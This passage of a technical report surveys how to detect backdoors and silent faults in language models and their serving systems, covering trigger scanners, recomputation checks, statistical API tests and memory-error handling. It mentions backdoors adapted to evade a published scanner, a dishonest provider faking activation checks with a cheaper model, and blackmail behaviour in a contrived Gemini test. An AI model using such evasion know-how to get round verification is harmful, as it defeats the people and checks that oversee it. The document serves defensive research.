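3. Put each candidate into prompts and score how the model reacts. Real triggers cause distinctive patterns in the model's attention and in its choice of next words.

The scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it needs no additional training or prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it can't scan proprietary models because it needs access to the model's files.

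*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

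The method depends on the model outputting its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A scanner that looks for repeated phrases would have had almost no evidence to use.

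*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for the trigger without generating text. In two small language models, the method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It found none of the 16 backdoors that Khilar adapted to evade it. In the eight models where the evasion consisted of added noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

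This drop from 100% to zero matters more than either number alone. The minimum distance of Hamming's code guarantees that it detects double flips, so publishing the code doesn't make it worse at catching accidental ones. The only evidence that a backdoor scanner works is its past successes, and an attacker can keep adjusting a backdoor until it passes a published scanner. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has none of the kinds of backdoor in the tests, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor made by someone who knows how the scanner works.

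### What can replace the reference copy

A specification of the model's behavior is one possible substitute. It might require that a coding assistant never insert security holes, which a tester can check without knowing the training data. But the tester still has to find the trigger, and this can be practically impossible, according to the theorem for query-only inspectors. A specification is more useful once the model is in use, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor, and the resulting output can violate the specification.

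If the poisoning happened during fine-tuning, an earlier version of the model may still be clean. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so an operator comparing the two versions has to look for differences that the fine-tuning doesn't explain. In the Harry Potter test, a score that compared the suspicious model with another one made the single relevant text stand out from the other 511. But comparing models is less useful if both have the same backdoor. The trigger in Gaperon-8B, for instance, dates from the original training, so every model fine-tuned from it could inherit the behavior.

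If investigators learn that a data source was malicious, they can use training records to find which models trained on it. Tracing a bad behavior back to the training examples that caused it is much harder.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing suspicious examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data didn't get rid of these traits, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers did. They still don't know exactly which examples pass on the behavior.

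A useful record would therefore have to include the text of each example and which model wrote it. It would also have to cover the whole dataset, because the 5,000 number lists in the German experiment were harmless or harmful depending on what else was in the training data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of an example, such as special templates, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this, but it makes sense because removing the names from their own data eliminated the German backdoor in all nine settings they tried.

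An auditor with complete records of the data, the program and the random numbers could in principle repeat the training and compare the new weights with the approved ones. If the calculation is exactly repeatable and the auditor chose the random numbers, a mismatch would show that the trainer had departed from the agreed procedure. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal poisoned data, because it would produce the same backdoor and the same fingerprint.

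## Detecting faults from the model's outputs

In August and September 2025, Claude models gave some users noticeably worse answers, even though the models hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The routing fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming option to read a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but on August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers caused many more to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). If a user's first message went to a wrong server, the rest of the conversation probably did too. About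 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

The configuration fault, on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips), occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug affected how the server picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server chooses among the most likely ones. To find these tokens quickly, Anthropic used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search drop the most likely token instead. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until late August, when engineers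 removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools also changed the result.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| routing | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | fix on September 4, complete by September 18 |
| configuration | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
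| compiler | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic gave the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until September 12, more than two weeks after the compiler bug appeared.

Error-correcting memory would have reported no errors, because no stored bit had flipped. The weights would have matched their fingerprint. A checksum on the matrix multiplications would have missed the compiler bug, because the server picks the token after those multiplications. To catch all three faults, a check has to cover the whole path from request to answer.

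Anthropic's evaluations covered much of that path but didn't detect the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can get one word wrong and still answer a test question correctly. The faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

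Anthropic then switched to an exact search for the most likely tokens, which was slightly less efficient, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a problem in spring 2026 that users were again the first to notice. Claude Code had become worse after three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in one test.

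### Why honest repeats can differ

The oldest way to check an answer is to repeat the computation on another machine. This works well if healthy machines always give the same result, but language models often give different results, even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the server picks the most likely one.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The team asked it to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

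The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

A language model's answer to a prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that group affects how the chip divides up its sums. Yamamoto and Matsuura saw the same effect when they regrouped requests. People often attribute this variation to the parts of a graphics card finishing in an unpredictable order, but the parts of a language model that run during inference normally avoid that problem.

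Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of group size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the first version took 55 seconds instead of 26. A better attention program cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. The team attributes much of the slowdown to software it hadn't optimized.

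The fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. This is a serious limitation for fault detection, because a second machine with the same compiler could repeat a compiler bug exactly. A different kind of machine would be a more independent check, but its outputs would differ slightly even without a fault, so the comparison would need a tolerance.

### Comparing an answer with a recomputation

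Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a check with such a tolerance, called Token-DiFR. It uses the fact that the "random" numbers in token selection come from a formula with a starting number, the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them:

1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. Because all the tokens are already known, the model can process them together, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating them.
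3. At each position, the verifier adds the reproduced random numbers to the model's scores for the possible tokens. The token with the highest total is the one the verifier would have picked.
4. If the provider picked the same token, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the difference between the two tokens' totals.
5. The verifier caps extremely large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold set from honest runs.

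Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "Queens" and 5.1 for "New". If the provider picked "New", the gap is 0.2, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider picked a Thai character with a total of −2.6, the gap is 7.9, which suggests a fault.

The verifier always continues from the provider's own tokens, so an early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. If the provider wrote "New York City" where the verifier would have written about Queens, the verifier checks the next words against what should follow "New York City".

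On honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But a model with a small fault can match on more than 95%, so the verifier usually needs many tokens to tell the two apart. The table below gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models the team tested. The score covers only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1% and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

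| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Stored activations compressed to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the verifier and provider used different graphics cards, the check never detected the small temperature change because healthy runs varied too much between cards. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when both used the same type of card and the same software. A check that is more independent of the provider's setup therefore misses more small faults.

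In the test most like Claude's compiler bug, the server ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps failed to detect this because so few tokens were wrong. Counting only gaps larger than about 99.99% of those in honest runs detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Running both versions makes sense because the average is better at finding small errors spread over the whole answer.

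Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three companies' results differed more from the reference, but at least two of them were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. An alarm from this check shows that the provider's setup differs from the verifier's, and someone still has to find out whether the cause is a fault.

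A verifier can check outputs at temperature zero without a shared seed, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the provider's seed and method of choosing tokens. Both checks also require the weights, so Anthropic could check Claude this way but its customers couldn't.

### Comparing activations instead of tokens

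An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares activations, which change a little even when the chosen token stays the same. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier later recomputes them. The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least.

The verifier allows up to 38 of the 128 activations to differ in their exponents, and limits the differences in their fractions. In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the team secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they swapped the model, at least 125 did. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but the team expects small changes to the weights or prompt to be much harder to detect.

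*DiFR* includes a similar method that compresses the activations differently. This method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed hundreds.

Activation checks also miss some faults, because they don't cover the choice of token. With Claude's compiler bug, the model could have calculated the right probabilities before the server dropped the most likely token. The recorded activations would then have matched the recomputed ones, and the check would have passed. A dishonest provider could exploit this by writing the answer with a cheaper model, then running the finished text through the promised model to get valid activations.

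*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a language model partly on computers the developers didn't control. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The verifiers could save more time by checking only a random sample, since the computers' owners didn't know which answers would be checked and lost rewards for invalid ones.

### Test prompts and statistical comparisons

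Users without access to the weights can send test questions with known answers and count the mistakes. This method is easy to understand but not very sensitive. If a fault lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 1,500 questions both before and after the change for the difference to be twice the typical random variation. With 100 questions, a fault-free model's score would typically vary by about 4 points.

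Statistical tests can use differences that don't make an answer wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the service they want to check. Then they count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If *R* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *S* the average between two of the service's answers, and *M* the average between one of each, the difference is

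*D* = *R* + *S* − 2*M*.

If *R* and *S* are both 12 and *M* is 9, then *D* is 6. Two identical models should give a *D* close to zero, because answers from different groups would match as often as answers from the same group.

With about 250 answers and a false alarm rate of 5%, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of changes to the model. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of 31 services running unmodified models by chance, so most of the 11 were probably running models that differed from Meta's version.

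*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the test on smaller models with compressed weights. The detection rate never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. The paper also reports large differences between healthy copies of the same model, which could cause false alarms. The disagreement suggests that the test's sensitivity depends heavily on the model and the setup, so an operator should measure that sensitivity before relying on the test.

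For AI agents, which use tools such as web search, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a reference model and the service being tested pick each tool in the same fixed situations. If the reference model picks search 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the service picks each half the time, the difference is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This could reveal a change in the agent's decisions even if its writing stays the same.

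### A one-letter test

Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average the log probabilities over ten replies and compare these averages with those from ten earlier replies. To set the tolerance, they repeatedly split the 20 replies at random into two groups and see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

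The team compared this with two other tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Test | AUROC | Yearly cost of one sample an hour |
|---|---|---|
| the letter "x", with probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The one-letter test could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the test based on matching tokens could do so only when half were removed. A single letter can work so well because fine-tuning or compression usually changes nearly all the weights, which also affects answers to unrelated prompts. At one sample an hour, though, collecting ten new replies takes about ten hours.

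Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does without them by using prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

At temperature *T*, a token that scores *d* higher than another is *e*^(*d*/*T*) times as likely. If a small change to the model breaks a tie by 0.01, the favored token is only 1% more likely at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces the favored one.

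The team found such prompts by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those that got more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tried. The resulting test detected small changes about as well as methods that use probabilities, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

At a 5% false alarm rate, an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a healthy service. Running a second test after each alarm would reduce that number, but would also delay detecting real faults.

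### Periodic tests and memory scrubbing

Sending test prompts at regular intervals resembles memory scrubbing, which protected memory uses to find errors in data that programs rarely read. Ordinary reads check only the data a program requests, so a flipped bit elsewhere can go unnoticed until a second flip in the same word makes the error uncorrectable. Scrubbing hardware reads through the memory during idle periods, repairs single flips and writes the corrected data back. If flips are random and rare, halving the time between passes roughly halves the number of words that collect two flips over a given period.

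Scrubbing can check every memory address within a known time, but a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different ten-token prompts. Test prompts are therefore much better at finding faults that affect nearly every answer than faults that affect only certain inputs.

Scrubbing also checks each word against its own check bits and can often correct errors in it. A wrong answer to a test prompt doesn't show whether a weight, a setting or the compiler caused it. Operators could use test prompts to decide when to run more specific checks, including comparing all the weights with the reference copy.

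### Faults that these checks miss

A fault on a single machine is hard to find from outside because a tester usually can't choose which server answers. When Claude's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 100 at random would have had a 45% chance (0.992^100) of never reaching a wrong server, and any request that did reach one might still have received a normal answer. Sticky routing makes this worse because it can send all of a tester's follow-up messages to the same healthy server. Operators can avoid the problem by sending test prompts directly to every machine, which would also help them find faulty processors.

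Test prompts are also unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Recomputing an answer can't reveal a backdoor from poisoned training, because the reference copy has it too. If an attacker added the backdoor later by changing the running weights, recomputing with clean weights can reveal it, but only if the verifier checks a request that contains the trigger.

Any check that judges text by its style can miss a well-written wrong answer. Recomputation on a healthy copy of the model works better when a fault caused the mistake, as with the *SilentStriker* bit flips that ruined a model's math but left its writing fluent. The healthy copy would have assigned higher probability to different tokens, so the verifier could detect the difference without knowing the right answer. Recomputation can't catch a mistake that the healthy model would also have made.

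Recomputation also can't detect errors in the input the model received. The 2026 bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the model answered from an incomplete history. A verifier who reran the model on that history would have got the same answer, and the check would have passed. To find such a fault, an operator would have to compare what the model received with what the application was supposed to send.

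## What should happen when an error is detected

A failed check protects users only if it leads to a response. An operator can discard one answer, recompute it, reload the weights, remove a machine or stop the whole service. After a memory parity error, the early PC could only stop until someone switched it off. Despite its name, the "non-maskable interrupt" (NMI) that signaled the error could be turned off.

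### What "non-maskable" meant

Like the PC XT, the IBM PC-AT let software block the NMI outside the processor, according to Microsoft's *What does an NMI error mean?* (2007). According to IBM's *Miscellaneous system functions and ports, Nonmaskable interrupt (nmi)*, the IBM 560 had the NMI disabled at power-on, and HP's Vectra blocked it until the system software enabled it. Blocking it at power-on makes sense because memory contains random values then, and many parity checks would fail before the startup program had written to it. But if that program then didn't enable the NMI, a parity error would never interrupt the processor.

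A useful alarm needs three properties, and hardware often has one without the others:

- The signal arrives.
- The people whose mistakes or misconduct it would reveal can't switch it off.
- The system holds back the bad data until the alarm has a response.

Error signals can stop when errors are most frequent. *Memory Errors and Dell EMC PowerEdge YX4X Server Memory RAS Features* (Chin, 2020) describes servers that temporarily stop logging corrected errors from a memory module if there are enough of them to slow the server down. The administrator gets one message about this instead of a running count.

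Administrators can also turn off many error signals. On Linux, they can turn off the log messages for uncorrectable memory errors, although the system still counts the errors, according to Linux kernel documentation's *Reliability, Availability and Serviceability*. NVIDIA's *Change ECC State* shows that users can turn off error correction on some graphics cards but not on others. A second reporting route makes errors harder to hide. NVIDIA (2023) says its data-center cards can report memory repairs "out of band", meaning through a connection that doesn't depend on the server's operating system.

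The third property is often missing even when the hardware reports the error. According to the Linux documentation, the memory controller sends each word to the processor even if it contains an error, and reports the error separately. On the A6000, programs could use such data for about 10 milliseconds.

AI services can hold back data more easily, because a server can wait to send an answer until the checks finish. Users notice the delay only if they expect to see the words as the model writes them. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the server releases them in checked blocks of 32, the first words appear about 0.6 seconds late. Holding back output matters more for an AI agent that sends payments or deletes files, since a later correction may not undo the action.

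### From halting the machine to limiting the damage

A modern server's response to bad data depends on whether the processor has used it. If it has, the processor raises a machine check. Chin explains that the whole system crashes if the data belonged to the core of the operating system, but that the operating system can end a single program if the data belonged only to that program. If a background scan finds the error first, the hardware can mark the data as bad without stopping anything yet. Dell's servers scan all their memory every 24 hours by default, or every four hours if the owner chooses.

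The Linux kernel documentation's *hwpoison* explains that Linux normally leaves a program running until it tries to use the marked page, a small block of memory. ("Poison" here refers to the mark, not to poisoned training data.) Waiting is safe because any attempt to read the page causes another machine check. A program that can handle memory errors can instead request an immediate warning, so that it can drop the damaged object and continue.

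AI servers would be good candidates for an immediate warning. If the damaged page held weights, the server could reload that page from the model file. If it held the stored activations of one conversation, the server could discard only that conversation. These Linux features cover the computer's main memory, but most models run from the memory on graphics cards.

On older NVIDIA cards, an uncorrectable memory error affected every program running on the card. The A100 and H100 limit the damage in three steps:

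1. Error containment ends the program that encountered the error and stops the bad data from spreading.
2. The driver marks the damaged page as unusable, so no other program receives it.
3. At the next reset, the card replaces the damaged row of memory with one of up to 512 spares, and the page becomes usable again.

When containment fails, the card raises a flag to show that it needs a reset as soon as possible, whereas a pending row replacement can wait for scheduled maintenance.

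A single error isn't always a reason to replace a card. Some of the small, fast memory inside the processor has only parity protection, and background radiation occasionally flips a bit there. NVIDIA expects this on healthy cards and requires more than four uncorrectable errors of this kind before it accepts a card for replacement.

### How well containment works in practice

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied error logs from a University of Illinois computing center with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The records cover about two and a half years for the A100s but less than five months for the H100s. Over those periods, the A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors and the H100s had 24.

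The recovery features mitigated 92% of the errors on the H100s, or 22 of 24. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. The logs also list 19 containment failures on the H100s, far more than the two unmitigated errors. The 92% rate counts only failures that closely followed one of the 24 errors. The other failures may have come from different memory on the chip, but containment could also succeed less than 92% of the time.

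"Mitigated" also means only that the card stayed usable. All ten jobs that encountered a contained memory error failed, five on each type of card. Containment protects other programs on the card, but the affected user still loses work.

Recovery times varied widely, even on the same server. On November 6, 2024, an uncorrectable error on one H100 ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours. The server didn't accept new work for another 19 hours. Five days later, a contained error ended another job there, and the server restarted in about two minutes. The average downtime after a GPU failure of any kind was 0.88 hours for A100 servers and 2.2 hours for H100 servers. Part of this downtime is waiting, because operators usually let a server's other jobs finish before restarting it.

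These delays add up for large jobs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needs all 608 H100s at once. With a recovery time of 2.2 hours, the job needed 5% more GPUs as spares to stay available 99.9% of the time. Cutting the recovery time to five minutes reduced the spares needed to 2%.

### Choosing a response for AI inference

Losing a job usually matters less in inference than in training, because the weights don't change and the server loses only the answers in progress. The main loss is the time before the server can answer again.

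*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 weeks of failures in an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs. The cluster runs about 150 copies of various models, most on eight GPUs or fewer. There were 5,762 restarts, about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. The logs show only one contained memory error. At the Illinois H100s' error rate, the cluster would have had about 31 uncorrectable errors. The newer GPUs may be more reliable, or the monitoring system may have missed some errors because it kept only the latest error code for each GPU.

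Most of the restarts therefore followed software crashes that left the GPU and its memory intact. NVIDIA's new system keeps the weights in GPU memory under the control of a separate program, so a standby copy of the inference software can connect to them after a crash. In tests with four models, this took 5 to 6 seconds, compared with 80 to 157 seconds for an ordinary restart. After a memory error, the system always reloads the weights instead of reusing them, and recovery on a healthy GPU takes 22 to 55 seconds.

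The new system recovers this quickly because it reuses the weights, so it also keeps any undetected corruption that an ordinary restart would remove by reloading them. It prevents the inference software from overwriting the weights, because any attempt to write to them ends that program first, but a bit flip can still change them. Comparing the weights with their fingerprint before reusing them would solve this problem and should add little time to a five-second recovery.

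When an answer looks suspicious, recomputing it is usually the best first response, because this tests the alarm and can also repair the result. Altenbernd and colleagues recomputed steps during training, where a false alarm on their largest model would mean repeating one step of about 12 seconds. The second run should use a different machine. Many operators keep idle spares in case a machine fails, and these could do the recomputing. Ma and colleagues note that Google used standby machines to look for silent corruption while training Gemini.

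Long conversations take much more work to recompute. *GhostServe* (2026) gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights that can take 20 minutes to read a million tokens on eight H100s. Its system avoids this recomputation after a crash by keeping a protected copy of the stored activations. After silent corruption, however, that copy may contain the same wrong values, so the server would have to go back to a point before the fault or recompute everything.

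Removing a machine also affects people whose answers were fine. In *LUMEN*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a service with four copies of Llama 3 70B and shut one down. The average wait for the first token was 4.7 seconds until the service recovered, up from 1.2 seconds before the failure. Only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed copy. The rest slowed down because the three remaining copies had to handle all the work. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes a system that reduces recovery time to about 30 seconds by redirecting work around the failed machine while it restarts.

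A reasonable set of rules for an ordinary online service would be:

| Alarm | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| corrected memory error | keep running and count it | schedule a repair |
| uncorrectable memory error | discard the affected answers, reset the card and reload the weights | replace the card |
| failed arithmetic check | withhold the answer and recompute it elsewhere | remove the machine |
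| weights differ from the reference copy | take the machine out of service, save the changed weights, then reload | investigate tampering and check every other machine |
| unusual activations or output | recompute the answer | ask a person to investigate |
| faults on many machines after a software update | undo the update | stop the service |
| backdoor in the approved model | stop using the model | switch to a version from before the poisoning |

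It is important to save the changed weights before reloading, because reloading destroys the evidence. One flipped bit is probably an accident, but the same change on twenty machines almost certainly isn't. Neither reloading the weights nor recomputing the output helps against poisoning.

### A billion answers and a thousand false alarms

Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and a hardware fault affects ten of them. If its detector catches 70% of faults and raises a false alarm on one healthy answer in a million, it will produce about seven true alarms and 1,000 false ones each day. In this illustrative case, the detector can't be trusted to shut down the service, despite its low false alarm rate.

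| | Answers per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 7 |
| Healthy | almost 1 billion | about 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 144 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to seven in a billion. Existing detectors have far higher rates. If the checks in *TrainSDC* had the same false alarm rate on answers as on training steps, they would raise about 614,000 false alarms a day.

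The harm from a thousand false alarms depends on the response. Recomputing 1,007 answers out of a billion adds almost no computation. But if every alarm took a server out of use for 2.2 hours, the average for the Illinois H100s, about 92 servers would be out at any moment, and nearly all of them would be healthy.

A second check can make the alarms much more reliable. If recomputation wrongly disagrees with one healthy answer in a thousand, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms remains. If it also confirms all seven real alarms, seven of the eight remaining alarms are real. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An unusual prompt that causes errors in both could produce many more false alarms.

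Operators can also count alarms for each server, because a defective server tends to raise them repeatedly. If the thousand daily false alarms fall at random on 10,000 servers, a healthy server gets one every ten days on average. A rule that removes any server with four alarms in a day would remove a healthy one about once a month. The rule would miss a brief fault that never recurs, but removing the server wouldn't help with that.

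An uncorrectable error in SECDED memory means that stored bits have changed and the controller can't safely restore them. Stopping the program that needs the data is therefore justified the first time this happens, even if such errors are extremely rare. A mismatched weight fingerprint is similarly strong evidence that the weights have changed, as long as the operator compares it with the right version of the model.

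A statistical alarm shows only that a value is unusual. When faults are rare enough, most unusual values come from fault-free models, so an alarm can justify a second check but often not an automatic shutdown.

Hardware alarms can still be wrong if the detector is flawed. The Linux kernel documentation warns that some expansion cards report parity errors that never happened, because their makers didn't follow the specification. Dell had a similar problem when an update meant to improve detection increased its servers' warnings about frequent corrected errors, but memory tests didn't confirm the extra warnings. Dell then changed how the servers raise this warning.

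### When stopping is dangerous

The case for stopping assumes that no answer is better than a wrong one. For a chatbot this is often true, though outages do harm too, especially if a hospital or an emergency service depends on the model. Most random bit flips have little effect on the answer, so a strict policy would cause many interruptions to prevent a few mistakes. Attackers may also be able to cause alarms deliberately, as *GPUThor* did.

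Stopping the computer in a moving vehicle can be more dangerous than the fault. A car on a highway travels about 30 meters a second, so even the five-second recovery in NVIDIA's tests would leave it without steering for 150 meters, and a 107-second restart for more than three kilometers. NVIDIA says in its guide to memory errors on its data-center cards that its products aren't designed for uses such as aircraft or life support, so its practice of ending the affected program isn't a suitable model for cars.

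The vehicle still shouldn't use data known to be wrong. It should stop relying on the faulty component while something else keeps control. A second computer could take over, or a simpler controller could slow the car and stop it at the side of the road. Comparing two computers' outputs can reveal a fault but not which computer has it, so designers may need a third computer to break the tie or a separate check on each.

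For very brief faults, an approximate repair may be safer than switching. Ranger's limits on activations, for example, brought a car's steering angle back to within half a degree of the correct angle. A car can tolerate that error for a fraction of a second, though a similar repair would not suit data that must be exact, such as a bank balance. The system should still raise an alarm after the repair, because a fault that keeps returning means the car needs to stop soon.

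A vehicle therefore needs the same detectors as a data center, and arguably better ones, but it has to respond differently when they find an error. Engineers have to choose that response in advance because neither the computer nor the passenger has time to work it out once a fault occurs.

### Who gets the alarm and who can override it

The alarm should go first to the software that delivers the answer, because only that software can withhold the answer in time. The operator also needs to know which part failed. According to the Linux documentation, this can be hard to determine even for ordinary memory, because a processor often spreads data over several memory modules. Large operators automate some of this work. For example, Facebook Research's *row_remap* tool looks for graphics cards with pending or failed memory row replacements. These cards may need to be reset or replaced.

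If the weights have changed, the alarm should go to both the security team and the hardware team. A technician who assumes a memory chip is faulty might replace the card and reload the model, which would erase the traces of an attack.

The provider should tell users if an error has already given them a wrong answer that could matter. It has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting the error is bad publicity and the user may never notice. For services where mistakes are serious, the contract could require the provider to report confirmed faults and to keep alarm records that its administrators can't delete.

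Someone has to be able to override a statistical alarm, or its false alarms would make the service unusable. The engineer on duty can reasonably do this after a second check, with a record of who did it and why. The override should expire, so that a detector switched off for maintenance doesn't stay off afterward.

There is much less to decide after an uncorrectable memory error. An engineer may choose to keep the other programs on the card running, but has no good reason to release the damaged data as if it were correct. When an alarm reports that weights have changed, no one who could have made the change should be able to approve an override. A model that helps run its own servers shouldn't be able to approve one either, because its decision would depend on the weights under suspicion.
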